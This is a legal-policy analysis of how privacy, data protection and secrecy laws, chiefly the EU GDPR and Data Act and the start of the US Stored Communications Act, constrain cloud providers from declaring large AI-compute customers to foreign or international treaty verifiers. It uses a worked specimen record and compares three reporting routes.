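# Declaring Cloud Customers to Foreign and International Verifiers: Privacy, Data Protection and Secrecy Law

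## What a provider would declare, and to whom

Cloud-customer declarations are a proposed tool for verifying international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that rent out computing power would regularly report to a government or an international organisation which customers had used very large amounts of it, and how much, when and where. Computing power is useful to track because developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and many rent them. A large rented cluster is also harder to hide than an algorithm, because it leaves contracts, invoices and electricity bills, most of them held by the company that rents it out. Privacy, data protection and secrecy laws limit what that company may tell outsiders about its customers, and many of these laws are strictest when the outsider is a foreign government.

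A *provider* is a company that rents out computing power from data centers, such as the general cloud company Amazon Web Services or the AI cloud specialist CoreWeave. A *tenant* is the provider's customer, usually another company. A *declaration* is a regular report that the provider must file whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing, unlike a response to a search warrant. The *verifier* is the foreign government or international organisation that checks declarations.

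### The chemical weapons precedent

The nearest working model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which bans chemical weapons and provides for monitoring of the civilian chemical industry to check compliance. The Convention binds states, so each member must pass laws that bind its companies. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's international body, each member must also name a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW on the state's behalf. A company declares its activity to that office once it handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical; the threshold varies by type of chemical, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a page from India's National Authority. The National Authority then sends the OPCW an initial declaration and annual declarations of past and anticipated activity. OPCW's *Chemical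 Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) lists these submissions as obligations, and lists as good practice that the office first check what plants and traders report against other sources and resolve discrepancies. International inspectors visit the declared plants afterwards, and the Convention has confidentiality rules for what the OPCW learns.

No AI treaty provides for anything like customer declarations to a verifier, which exist only in research proposals. Governments have, however, begun to sign joint texts on AI technology. In *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, Combs (2026) reported that officials from ten states, including the United States, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer and misuse of such technology.

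### What the proposals would have providers report

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would require organisations that own or use AI computing power on a large scale, including cloud providers, to declare their large clusters of chips and their large uses of them. The verifier would then check that the declarations are accurate and complete, searching for hidden clusters and for undeclared jobs on known ones. A cluster counts as large if it has thousands of high-end chips, and a use counts as large if it takes as much computation as those chips could do in several months. Baker, Kulp and colleagues add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical.

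The declarations of use that Baker and colleagues describe would cover the training code, the training and usage data, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a finished AI model). They do not expect anyone to hand these over openly. They rely instead on hardware that would let a verifier run an agreed test on the material and learn only the result, and they say that much of this hardware still needs development. Declarations of ownership worry them less. An adversary could use a list of data centers to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

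A list of tenants and how much computing each used falls between these two kinds of declaration. It reveals more than a declaration of ownership does, but it contains no weights, data or code, and a provider could compile most of it today. It would also help to establish whether the provider or the tenant is to blame when someone breaks the rules on rented chips, a problem that Baker and colleagues raise. Suspicion would fall on the tenant if the provider had reported the job, and on the provider if it had not.

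The idea of using providers' records began in proposals for national regulation. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed it from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who is really behind an account. Their list of possible requirements includes the customer's company name, proof of incorporation and directors, as well as the home addresses, dates of birth, nationalities and government identification numbers of key personnel and beneficial owners (the individuals who ultimately own or control the company). Providers would keep these records on file, monitor usage and report to the US government any customers who matched a high-risk profile.

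*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) likewise separates keeping records from reporting them. It suggests that in many cases a provider should hold the information and release it only when existing law requires, though regulators might want automatic reports of large training runs. It calls for international adoption but leaves the legal analysis across jurisdictions to later work. That gap is wide, because a treaty declaration would reverse the usual default by requiring the provider to report every job above the threshold to a recipient abroad.

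Among recent proposals, one in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) comes closest to a routine customer declaration. Twice a year, providers would report each customer's total computation, with supporting billing and usage records, to the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or to BIS-accredited auditors. The reports would help enforce a rule that does not yet exist, under which foreign providers could buy American chips only if they limited how much computation they sold to non-US customers. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access. Avellar and Grunewald think their methods could also serve future international agreements. They call the reporting method "relatively invasive" and suggest confining it to heavy users in high-risk jurisdictions.

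### A specimen record

The unit of such a declaration is the *large-job record*, an entry stating that a tenant used more than a set amount of computing power, with the size, dates and place. Suppose a company rents 16,000 chips in one data center for 60 days. Drawing on the fields in these proposals, its record might look like this:

| Field | Specimen entry | Does the provider hold it? | Main sensitivity |
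|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's legal name | A private company | Yes | Company data |
| Ultimate parent | The company at the top of the ownership chain | Sometimes; otherwise it must ask and check | Company data; personal data if the owner is an individual |
| Contact person | A named employee | Yes | Personal data |
| Email and IP addresses | Addresses that account users log in from | Yes | Personal data where they lead to an individual |
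| Means of payment | Transfer from a company bank account | Yes | Commercial secret; personal data if it is someone's own card |
| Site | One data center | Yes | Commercial secret; possible state secret |
| Chip count | 16,000 | Yes | Commercial secret; possible state secret |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 April | Yes | Commercial secret |
| Estimated FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | No, it must calculate it | Commercial secret; possible state secret |
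| Type of workload | Training an AI model | No, it must infer it or ask the tenant | Commercial secret; possible state secret |

The record leaves out the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers on Egan and Heim's list. A provider might need them to check a tenant, but a foreign verifier probably wouldn't need them in a routine report.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the usual measure of a training run is the total number of them. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula. The provider multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, by utilisation (the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice) and by the seconds in use. Sixty days contain 5,184,000 seconds. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip and a utilisation of 40%, the sum is

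$$16{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.40 \times 5{,}184{,}000 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Whether that is a lot depends on the treaty's compute threshold, which also determines how many tenants raise legal questions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The specimen cluster would pass the lower threshold after 26 minutes and the upper one in less than two days. The whole job would use about eight times the compute they estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model. But President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting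 threshold for training runs at 10^26 FLOP, which the same cluster would need six months to reach.

The estimate is also less certain than it looks. The invoice gives the chip count and dates, but peak speed depends on the chip model and the numerical precision of the calculation, and utilisation is an assumption unless the provider measures it. Heim and colleagues calculated that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 FLOP, which implies a peak of roughly 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. Using the specimen's peak of 10^15 instead gives 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 60% more for the same chip-hours. Unless a treaty fixes the peak figure for each chip and a default utilisation, two honest providers could declare quite different totals for the same job.

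Even a correct total can be misleading, because it covers everything the tenant did with the chips. The tenant may have trained one model or ten small ones, or run a finished model for its own users. Heim and colleagues therefore treat a customer's total as an upper bound on the size of any single job. If a tenant splits one project among several providers, each provider's total will understate the project, much as bank customers split deposits to stay under a reporting limit. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information to detect this, but that sharing is also a disclosure and needs a legal basis.

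Providers already hold most of the remaining fields. Heim and colleagues found, from privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers, that they routinely collect names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet), along with the hardware a customer orders and the hours it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that providers' existing data cover the core indicators that monitoring would need.

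Workload type would be the least reliable entry. The provider normally cannot look at the tenant's code or data, so it has to infer the workload from outside. Tens of thousands of chips working at a steady rate, with little traffic to the wider internet, suggest training. Heim and colleagues cite software that told AI workloads apart, across ten model designs, with 95% accuracy. But researchers have mostly tested such software on jobs they generated themselves, and a 5% error rate may be far too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that nobody has systematically tested such software against tenants who disguise their work. The provider could ask the tenant, but Egan and Heim warn that a stated purpose is hard to check. A sensible form would mark this entry as either the tenant's statement or the provider's inference, so that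 foreign recipients do not mistake a guess for a fact.

### Which fields are sensitive

*Personal data* means information about an identified or identifiable living person, as opposed to a company. Heim and colleagues found this distinction somewhat reassuring, because large AI jobs belong mostly to a small number of corporations, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects individuals while typically restricting company data less. Most of the record is about companies, but the contact person, the email addresses and often the IP addresses concern individuals, as does the parent field when one person owns the company. The provider could keep the contact fields, including IP addresses, and send only the rest. However, Egan and Heim list logins from a country of concern among the signs of a high-risk customer, and a verifier without IP addresses would find it harder to spot a front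 company.

Some laws, especially American ones, instead distinguish *content* from *non-content* records. Content is what a tenant stores or computes, such as its training data, code and model weights. Non-content records are facts about the account, such as name, payment and usage. The specimen contains no content in this sense, which is the main legal difference between it and the declarations of use that Baker and colleagues describe. Workload type comes closest to content, because the provider infers it from how the job behaves. Heim and colleagues caution that analysing some technical metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

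*Commercially secret data* is information that has value because competitors lack it and that its holder takes care to protect. A rival could learn a good deal from the chip count and dates. Running 16,000 chips for 60 days takes 23 million chip-hours. Peak speeds are public, so a rival that assumes utilisation between 30% and 50% can place the training run between 2.5 and 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Deleting the FLOP estimate from the record would therefore protect very little. The rival could also estimate the tenant's budget, since the run would cost about $46 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The end date suggests when a new model might be ready for testing and sale. From a second record six months later, with twice as many chips, the rival could also infer the direction of the tenant's plans.

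Delayed reporting makes some of this information less sensitive. Under a twice-yearly schedule, the record of a job that ended on 29 April might not reach the verifier until July, by which time the launch may be public. But a competitor would still not know the budget or the size of the run. The record also contains the provider's own secrets, since a full set of entries lists its largest customers and shows how busy each of its sites is.

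*State secrets* are facts that a government protects by law because disclosing them could harm national security or other vital interests. A tenant might be a defence ministry, or a contractor whose work is classified, unknown to the provider. Site and chip count could also matter when the tenant is civilian, because a verifier that collects the records of every large job from one country learns where that country's computing capacity is and who depends on it. A provider's lawyer who reviews the entries one at a time could easily miss what they reveal together.

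### Three routes to a verifier

The same record raises different legal problems depending on who receives it first. Baker and colleagues allow the verifier to be either a government body or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected on behalf of many states.

In **Route A**, the provider reports directly to a foreign government. For example, a Malaysian cloud company might send customer totals to BIS as a condition of buying American chips. The verifier gets the unfiltered record, but the provider may be required to release it under one legal system and forbidden to under another. Some countries have a *blocking law*, which prohibits people or companies from giving information to foreign authorities without permission.

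Under **Route B**, the provider reports to an international organisation. This should be easier to accept politically because no single rival government controls the files. But the organisation's member states will want to see what it holds, and it usually has no power of its own to make a private company report, so a national law has to require it.

In **Route C**, the provider reports to its own *national authority*, the government office that collects declarations, and that office passes them to the verifier. Chemical companies already report this way. The provider deals only with a domestic office under domestic law, and the transfer abroad becomes an act of the state. A US provider that reports to BIS has completed only the first step. Route C's weakness is that a state that wants to hide a project can remove the entry before it forwards the rest. Scher and colleagues expect so little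 trust between Washington and Beijing that their agreement allows each to verify the other independently. Route C also needs a rule for providers that operate across borders. If an American company rents chips in Ireland to an Indian tenant, a treaty has to specify whether the American or the Irish authority receives the record.

A treaty could also call for changes to the record before it is sent. *Aggregation* means reporting totals for a group of tenants instead of figures for each. *Pseudonymisation* replaces a tenant's name with a code that can be turned back into the name only with separately held information.

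For any version of the record, on any route, a drafter or a provider's lawyer has four questions to answer:

1. **May the provider disclose it?** A statute, a contract or a duty of secrecy may forbid disclosure even where the provider is willing.
2. **Can anyone compel disclosure?** Permission alone would leave the scheme voluntary, and tenants with something to hide would move to providers that decline to take part.
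3. **May the record leave the country?** A provider may be free to give a file to a ministry across the street and still need approval to send the same file abroad.
4. **What may the recipient do with it?** A verifier that checks a treaty limit might also want to enforce export controls, prosecute a tenant or brief its own industry, and a provider has little control once the file has gone.

The law can treat the fields in a declaration differently. A provider might be free to send a chip count abroad but required to keep the contact person's email address in the country.

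## European Union: data protection law and the Data Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the entries about people in the specimen record. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, limits what cloud providers may give foreign governments from the rest of the record. Both laws can apply to companies based outside the EU. The GDPR covers any provider that handles the record as part of the business of an EU office. The Data Act covers any provider with customers in the EU, though its limits on disclosure to foreign governments apply only to data held there.

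### Which entries are personal data

Under Recital 14 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the regulation does not cover data about legal persons, including a company's name, legal form and contact details. If the tenant is an ordinary company, its name, its corporate parent, the chip count, the dates, the FLOP estimate and any general address, such as the compliance department's mailbox, fall outside the regulation.

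A named contact person's details are personal data. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice held, in a Czech dispute over who had signed documents for Covid-19 tests, that the names, signatures and contact details of company representatives are personal data, even if the only reason to disclose them is to show who acts for the company. In *Breyer* (2016) the Court had ruled similarly on dynamic IP addresses, where a website's operator has legal means of finding out who was behind them. A cloud provider can usually identify a user without outside help by matching a login to an account.

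If the tenant is a sole trader, the whole record is personal data, because the chip count and dates describe what one identifiable person did. The position is less clear for companies named after people. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), a case about publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients, the Court held that a legal person can claim data protection rights in so far as its official name identifies someone, but Recital 14 of the GDPR excludes company names without exception. A cautious provider would treat a name such as "Maria Keller GmbH" as personal data.

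The treaty's threshold determines how often this matters. At the specimen's speed and utilisation and the illustrative $2 per chip-hour, renting chips for 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which hardly any sole trader could pay. The 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring costs about $14,000, which a freelance developer might well spend.

### Controller or processor

The GDPR assigns duties by role. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf. The provider is normally the controller for account data, because it collects names, payment details and login addresses for its own billing and security. The tenant is usually the controller for personal data that it stores or trains on, with the provider as its processor.

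Under Article 28, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. A foreign government's order does not fall under this exception. A processor that hands over the data on its own initiative becomes a controller for that disclosure and is liable as one.

The specimen contains no tenant content, so the provider can decide about most of it as controller. The entries for login addresses and workload type need more care. If the tenant manages its own user accounts on the provider's systems, the provider may hold the login addresses of the tenant's employees only as a processor. If the provider opened the tenant's files to identify the workload type, it would exceed the tenant's instructions. It can avoid opening them by inferring the type from power use or network traffic.

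### A legal basis for reporting

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR for each use of personal data. The provider collected the contact person's email address to run an account. Sending it to a verifier is a different use and needs its own justification.

The obvious candidate for a legal basis is Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, which covers processing necessary to comply with a legal obligation. Under Article 6(3), the obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state to which the controller is subject, and that law must serve a public interest and be proportionate. Suppose the United States required an Irish provider to report its tenants to BIS, the export-control agency, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. The rule might bind the provider in the United States, and the provider might lose its chips for breaking it, but the rule would not be a legal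 obligation under Article 6.

A treaty alone may not be enough. As with the Chemical Weapons Convention, a provider's lawyer would want to see a national or EU law that implements the treaty and specifies the reportable fields.

No EU law currently requires cloud providers to declare their customers to foreign or international verifiers. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the specimen job exceeds. But that duty falls on the developer, and the information goes to an EU institution. The Data Act lets public bodies that have an exceptional need demand data from companies for a specific task. That power is poorly suited to regular reports, and a pending amendment would limit it to public emergencies.

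A provider can rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks carried out in the public interest or under official authority, only if EU or national law gives it the task, because Article 6(3) applies here too.

The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). Mondaq's *Developments in data protection law* summarises the test in draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. The interest must be lawful, specific and real, and the processing must be necessary for it. The provider must then weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. A provider could name a real interest, since it needs to keep buying chips. But in *Meta Platforms* (2023) the Court held that a private company cannot, in principle, invoke a legitimate interest in sharing data with law enforcement, because that aim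 is unrelated to its business. The Court added that a legal obligation could justify such sharing.

A provider probably cannot justify declaring its customers by arguing that its business depends on its chip supply. Its commercial interest in declaring them exists only because a foreign government penalises providers that don't. If that were enough, any state with something to sell could get round Article 6(3).

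### Sending personal data out of the EU

Even with a legal basis, the provider needs a separate ground under Chapter V of the GDPR for any transfer. Under the EDPB's definition, as set out in Mondaq's *GDPR guidelines*, a transfer occurs when an exporter subject to the GDPR makes data available to another organisation that is in a non-EU country or is an international organisation. A Dublin provider therefore makes no transfer when it reports to an Irish ministry, but it does when it reports to an international verifier, even one with its office in Vienna.

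#### Foreign orders

Under Article 48, EU law recognises a foreign authority's demand for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement in force between the authority's country and the EU or a member state, as National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Requests from Third Country Authorities* (2024) explains. Article 48 does not completely ban transfers in response to such demands, because it leaves the other grounds in Chapter V open.

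The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024* (2025) applies a two-step test, first for a legal basis and then for a transfer ground. A well-drafted agreement can supply both, but one that requires the provider to report and contains no data protection safeguards supplies only the legal basis. The provider cannot avoid the test by sending the records through its own corporate group, because an Irish subsidiary that passes them to its American parent is also making a transfer.

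Article 48 covers only demands from authorities in other countries, so it does not apply to a demand from an international organisation. The rest of Chapter V still applies to what the provider sends.

#### Adequacy decisions

Article 45 provides the simplest ground for a transfer. The European Commission may decide that a country or an international organisation protects personal data adequately, after which exporters need no further safeguards. It has made no such decision for China. Its 2023 decision on the United States covers only companies that have certified that they follow certain privacy principles, so it does not cover transfers to BIS, a government agency.

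For a long time no international organisation had an adequacy decision either. According to the EPO, the European Patent Organisation was the first to receive one, which the Commission announced on 15 July 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission validates transfer of data with European Patent Organisation*, 2025). The organisation has 39 member states and receives personal data from patent applicants and national patent offices. Its legal immunities put it outside the GDPR, so it adopted its own data protection rules in June 2021, which the Commission found comparable to the GDPR (Inside Privacy, *Adequacy decision for the European Patent Organisation*). The EDPB had supported the decision, saying in its opinion that the case showed the GDPR's transfer rules can work for international organisations while respecting their status (SCL, *EDPB holds recent plenary including opinion on UK adequacy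 decision*).

An AI verifier could seek the same kind of decision from the Commission. It would need binding rules of its own and independent supervision, and the Commission would review the decision periodically, as it will for the patent body. But the patent body is an easy case, because its members are all European and a patent application names its inventors in a document that the office later publishes. A verifier with the United States and China as members would hold files that both countries' security services would like to read, and Article 45 requires the Commission to examine government access and onward transfers before it decides.

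#### Safeguards in a treaty

Without an adequacy decision, Article 46 allows transfers under "appropriate safeguards". The safeguard best suited to declarations is a legally binding and enforceable instrument between public authorities or bodies, under Article 46(2)(a). A treaty can qualify if it limits the purposes and the storage period, restricts onward transfers, and gives individuals enforceable rights.

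Companies rely on standard contractual clauses for most everyday transfers, but a foreign ministry is unlikely to sign a contract that lets people in the EU sue it. Even its signature might not be enough, because the Court held in *Schrems II* (2020) that an exporter must stop sending data when the law of the recipient's country prevents the recipient from honouring the clauses.

#### The public interest exception

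Article 49(1)(d), one of the exceptions for specific situations, permits a transfer that is "necessary for important reasons of public interest", provided that EU or member-state law recognises the interest. The AI Act's notification duty shows that the EU has an interest in knowing about large training runs, and a provider might try to rely on that interest.

The EDPB's 2018 guidelines on Article 49 make this difficult. A foreign authority's purpose does not qualify merely because the EU shares it in the abstract, although a treaty that the EU or its members have joined is evidence that they recognise the interest. Exporters also may not use the exception for transfers that are both large in scale and systematic. Twice-yearly declarations are systematic, but they might be small, since 200 tenants with two contact persons each would produce 800 personal entries a year. A provider could argue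 that the exception therefore applies, but a scheme meant to run for decades needs a more secure legal footing than an exception that regulators read narrowly. The exception is much better suited to a single answer to a verifier's question about one suspicious job.

### Reporting without suspicion: Opinion 1/15

A treaty that satisfies Chapter V must also respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the Court of Justice can stop the EU from concluding one that doesn't. In July 2017, in Opinion 1/15, it stopped a draft agreement with Canada. Airlines would have sent the Canadian authorities the booking records of every passenger flying from the EU to Canada. Canada would have run automated checks on the records for signs of terrorism or serious crime and kept them for five years.

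The Court's test comes from Articles 7, 8 and 52(1) of the Charter. An interference with privacy or data protection must have a basis in law, and a treaty can provide one. It must leave the essence of those rights intact and serve an objective of general interest. It must also go no further than is strictly necessary, so clear and precise rules must define its scope and guard against abuse.

Applying that test, the Court accepted the agreement's basic idea that Canada could receive data on all passengers, including those under no suspicion. The checks were meant to find people not yet known to the authorities, and they formed part of the border controls that every traveller to Canada must go through.

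The Court objected to much of the detail. It found the "general remarks" field too vague. Canada could keep passengers' records after they left the country only if there was objective evidence of a risk from them. It needed new grounds to use the data while passengers were in Canada and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or independent body. It could pass data to another government only if that country had an equivalent agreement with the EU or an adequacy decision. The Court also required independent oversight, and said the authorities must notify passengers whose data they had used once this would no longer harm an investigation.

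Declarations resemble the part of the scheme that the Court accepted. A verifier looking for secret training runs can't name its suspects in advance. The compute threshold also ties the people in the file to the purpose of the treaty, whereas buying a plane ticket to Canada creates no such tie, and a work email address reveals less about someone's life than an itinerary. On the other hand, renting chips involves no border control. The Court has repeatedly rejected laws that made telecoms companies keep data on practically all their users, and a very low threshold would make declarations more like those laws. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be much easier to defend than one of 10^22, unless the drafters could show that smaller runs are dangerous.

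The strict necessity test also applies to each field. If a compliance mailbox reaches the tenant just as well, the treaty cannot justify requiring an employee's name. IP addresses help expose front companies, but the verifier could wait to request them until an entry looks wrong. Requiring an individual owner's name is easier to justify, because without it two tenants with the same owner look unrelated. Once the verifier has checked an entry and found no problems, it should delete the personal fields but can keep the company data longer.

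The rule on onward disclosure may cause the most trouble on Route B. Under the reasoning in Opinion 1/15, an international organisation could not simply circulate the personal fields to all its members. A treaty could restrict those fields to the organisation's own inspectors and give member governments the other fields.

EU law protects companies as well as individuals from arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. The Court confirmed this in a 2020 case about a Luxembourg order to supply information for a Spanish tax investigation, and held that the company that received the order must be able to challenge it in court. A law on declarations would need to give providers a similar remedy.

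### The Data Act and company data

If the provider deletes the personal entries, it still holds a record of which company used how many chips, when and where. Chapter VII of the Data Act protects non-personal data of this kind against foreign governments. Article 32, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, works in stages:

1. Cloud providers must take all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or member-state law.
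2. EU law recognises a foreign judgment or administrative decision that demands such data only if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state.
3. Without an agreement, a provider that would risk such a conflict by complying may do so only under three conditions. The foreign legal system must require reasons, proportionality and a specific order. It must let a court review the provider's objection. And that court must be able to take account of interests that EU or national law protects.
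4. Even then, the provider hands over the minimum and tells the customer beforehand, with an exception for law enforcement.

A routine declaration almost inevitably fails the third stage because it covers every tenant above the threshold. The Act's example of a specific order is one with a sufficient link to certain suspects or infringements.

As Article 32 is worded, the third stage applies only if compliance would risk a conflict with another law. Recital 101 mentions national security, trade secrets and contractual promises of confidentiality as possible sources of conflict. If none of them creates a conflict, the article does not forbid the report. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for the Act, reads the article more strictly. According to its *International governmental access to data*, a provider not covered by a treaty may share data only if there is no conflict and the foreign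 legal system meets the required standards. A provider in Germany would be safer meeting both conditions.

#### Does Article 32 cover usage records?

Article 32 of the Data Act clearly protects the files a customer stores in the cloud. It is less clear whether it protects a declaration, which consists of the provider's own business records. The Act applies Chapter VII to "any non-personal data held in the Union" by cloud providers, and it defines data broadly enough to include an invoice. But the customer must receive notice of a request for "its data", and Recital 102 refers to protecting the systems on which data are stored, for example by encryption. Both passages fit stored files better than billing records.

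The broader reading is safer because the operative words contain no exception for account data, and a tenant's usage data can be the kind of commercially sensitive information that Recital 101 describes.

A provider might also argue that a dedicated cluster of 16,000 chips is not a cloud service, because the Act defines cloud services as giving on-demand access to a *shared* pool of computing resources. But Article 31 exempts custom-built services only from some of the duties about switching between providers and not from Chapter VII, which suggests that Chapter VII still covers them. A company that leases out an entire building of chips has a stronger argument that it is not providing a cloud service.

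Where the data is held matters more than either argument. The Bundesnetzagentur confirms that the rules do not cover data held outside the EU. If an American provider keeps its billing system in Virginia, Article 32 does not protect the usage records there, even if the chips are in Dublin and the tenant is French.

#### General rules, licences and international bodies

The second and third stages concern judgments and decisions of foreign courts and authorities. A general regulation that orders all providers to report twice a year is arguably neither a judgment nor a decision. The provider would still have to prevent conflicting access, because the first stage covers government access in any form.

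A provider might instead agree to report in return for a chip licence. The Data Act does not affect voluntary arrangements between private and public entities, but an arrangement is hardly voluntary if refusing it ends the provider's supply of chips. A regulator could therefore treat the licence condition as a foreign decision.

Requests from an international organisation also fall outside the second and third stages, but they may come under the first, which refers to "international" as well as third-country governmental access.

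#### What an agreement changes

An international agreement removes the main obstacle, because the Bundesnetzagentur treats access to non-personal data as always legitimate where a relevant treaty allows it. The Act gives mutual legal assistance treaties, under which states help each other with investigations, as an example, but its wording leaves room for other agreements. An AI treaty, unlike a joint political declaration, would qualify if it were in force between the country that wants the data and the EU or the relevant member state, and if it provided for such reports.

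The provider would still have to send only the minimum data, so the treaty should specify which fields to report instead of leaving each provider to decide. The provider would also still have to inform tenants. For regular reports, a standing notice in the rental contract seems sufficient, though the Data Act was written with individual requests in mind.

A provider must also ask the responsible national body for an opinion if it thinks that a foreign demand, such as one for site and chip count, may affect the national security or defence interests of the EU or a member state. The Bundesnetzagentur regards that opinion as binding. If the body does not reply within a month, the provider may refuse the demand.

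Tenants will be able to see some of this, because Article 28 of the Data Act obliges providers to describe on their websites what they do to prevent unlawful foreign government access. A provider that files declarations with the US government would have to word that description carefully. Heim and colleagues warned that oversight duties might make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies.

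### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The part on AI went ahead separately, but the part on data has not become law, so all the provisions above still apply unchanged. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, this position would keep the existing definition of personal data. That definition matters for records that replace names with codes. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start once Parliament has its own position, and Rudl expects that in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

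The Commission's proposal did not change the GDPR's transfer rules. A June draft of the governments' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would change them in one place, because of concerns about exchanging tax information. Germany had insisted in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) that automatic exchange of this information with non-EU countries must remain possible. Spain had circulated a paper on amending Article 49 for the same purpose, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*.

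The draft barely changes Article 49(1)(d), but it adds a recital under which important reasons of public interest include carrying out tax agreements that involve exchanges "on a periodic or automated basis". Member states would have to provide safeguards, and the responsible authority should stop a transfer if the individual's rights outweigh the public interest. This would answer the EDPB's objection to systematic transfers, but only for tax. The negotiators of an AI treaty could argue by analogy, since the recital gives tax as an example, but they would do better to ask for a sentence covering their treaty.

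The same draft would state explicitly that a conflict with member-state law under the Data Act includes a conflict with criminal laws that protect essential security interests. That would make it riskier for a provider to report sites and chip counts without a treaty. The existing conditions are unclear enough that Czechia, in comments published by the Council of the EU, asked the Commission for guidelines on requests from foreign governments.

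### The three routes under EU law

The table shows how these rules apply to each route. "Treaty" means a treaty in force for the EU or the relevant member state, together with an EU or national law that requires providers to report.

| Route | Without a treaty | With a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **A**: provider to foreign government | Personal entries: no. Company entries: only if no other law or duty of confidentiality stands in the way, and in Germany only if the foreign legal system also meets the Data Act's standards | Yes, if the treaty contains data protection safeguards and names the foreign recipient |
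| **B**: provider to international organisation | Personal entries: no. Company entries: only if no other law or duty of confidentiality stands in the way | Yes, under an adequacy decision for the organisation or safeguards in the treaty |
| **C**: provider to national authority, then verifier | First step: yes, if a proportionate national law requires it. Second step: personal entries only in exceptional cases, company entries subject to secrecy law | Yes, with safeguards in the treaty for the second step |

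Route C fits EU law best. The domestic statute gives the provider a legal basis under Article 6(1)(c) GDPR, and the transfer abroad is between public bodies, the situation described in Article 46(2)(a) GDPR. Article 32 of the Data Act addresses cloud providers and has little bearing on what a ministry forwards.

A member state might argue that Route C falls outside EU law because it concerns national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. In *Privacy International* (2020), a case about British intelligence agencies and telecoms companies, the Court held that EU privacy law still applies when a state orders private companies to hand over data. On that reasoning, the provider's report would remain subject to the GDPR even if the state's later use of the file were not.

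The treaty need not bind the whole EU, because Article 48 of the GDPR and Article 32 of the Data Act both accept an agreement with a single member state. Recital 102 of the GDPR allows member states to conclude agreements that involve transfers of personal data, provided the agreements protect individuals and do not affect EU law. But an agreement with Ireland alone would not cover records that a provider holds in Frankfurt.

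Until such a treaty exists, a provider in the EU can realistically report abroad only if the record is limited to company data, the tenant has agreed to the disclosure, and the provider has checked that no trade secret or security law forbids it.

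## United States: the Stored Communications Act and rules on reporting cloud customers

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR. The federal statute that bears most directly on declarations is the Stored Communications Act of 1986 (18 U.S.C. § 2701 et seq.). It protects the customers of communications and computing companies, whether people or corporations, so it covers the company entries in the specimen record as well as the personal ones. Under the Act, the recipient matters more than the type of data. An American provider can report to a foreign government more easily than to its own, which complicates Route C, the route that fits EU law best.

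According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, section 2701 of the Act makes it a crime to break into stored communications, section 2702 limits what a provider may disclose voluntarily, and section 2703 sets out the procedures that federal and state officers must follow to compel disclosure.

### Does renting out AI chips count?

The Act applies to a cloud company mainly as a provider of "remote computing service". Section 2711 of the U.S. Code defines this as offering "computer storage or processing services" to the public over an electronic communications system. Renting chips over the internet fits this wording well, because the tenant uploads code and data and the provider's machines process them. The definition does not exclude very large customers or specialised chips.

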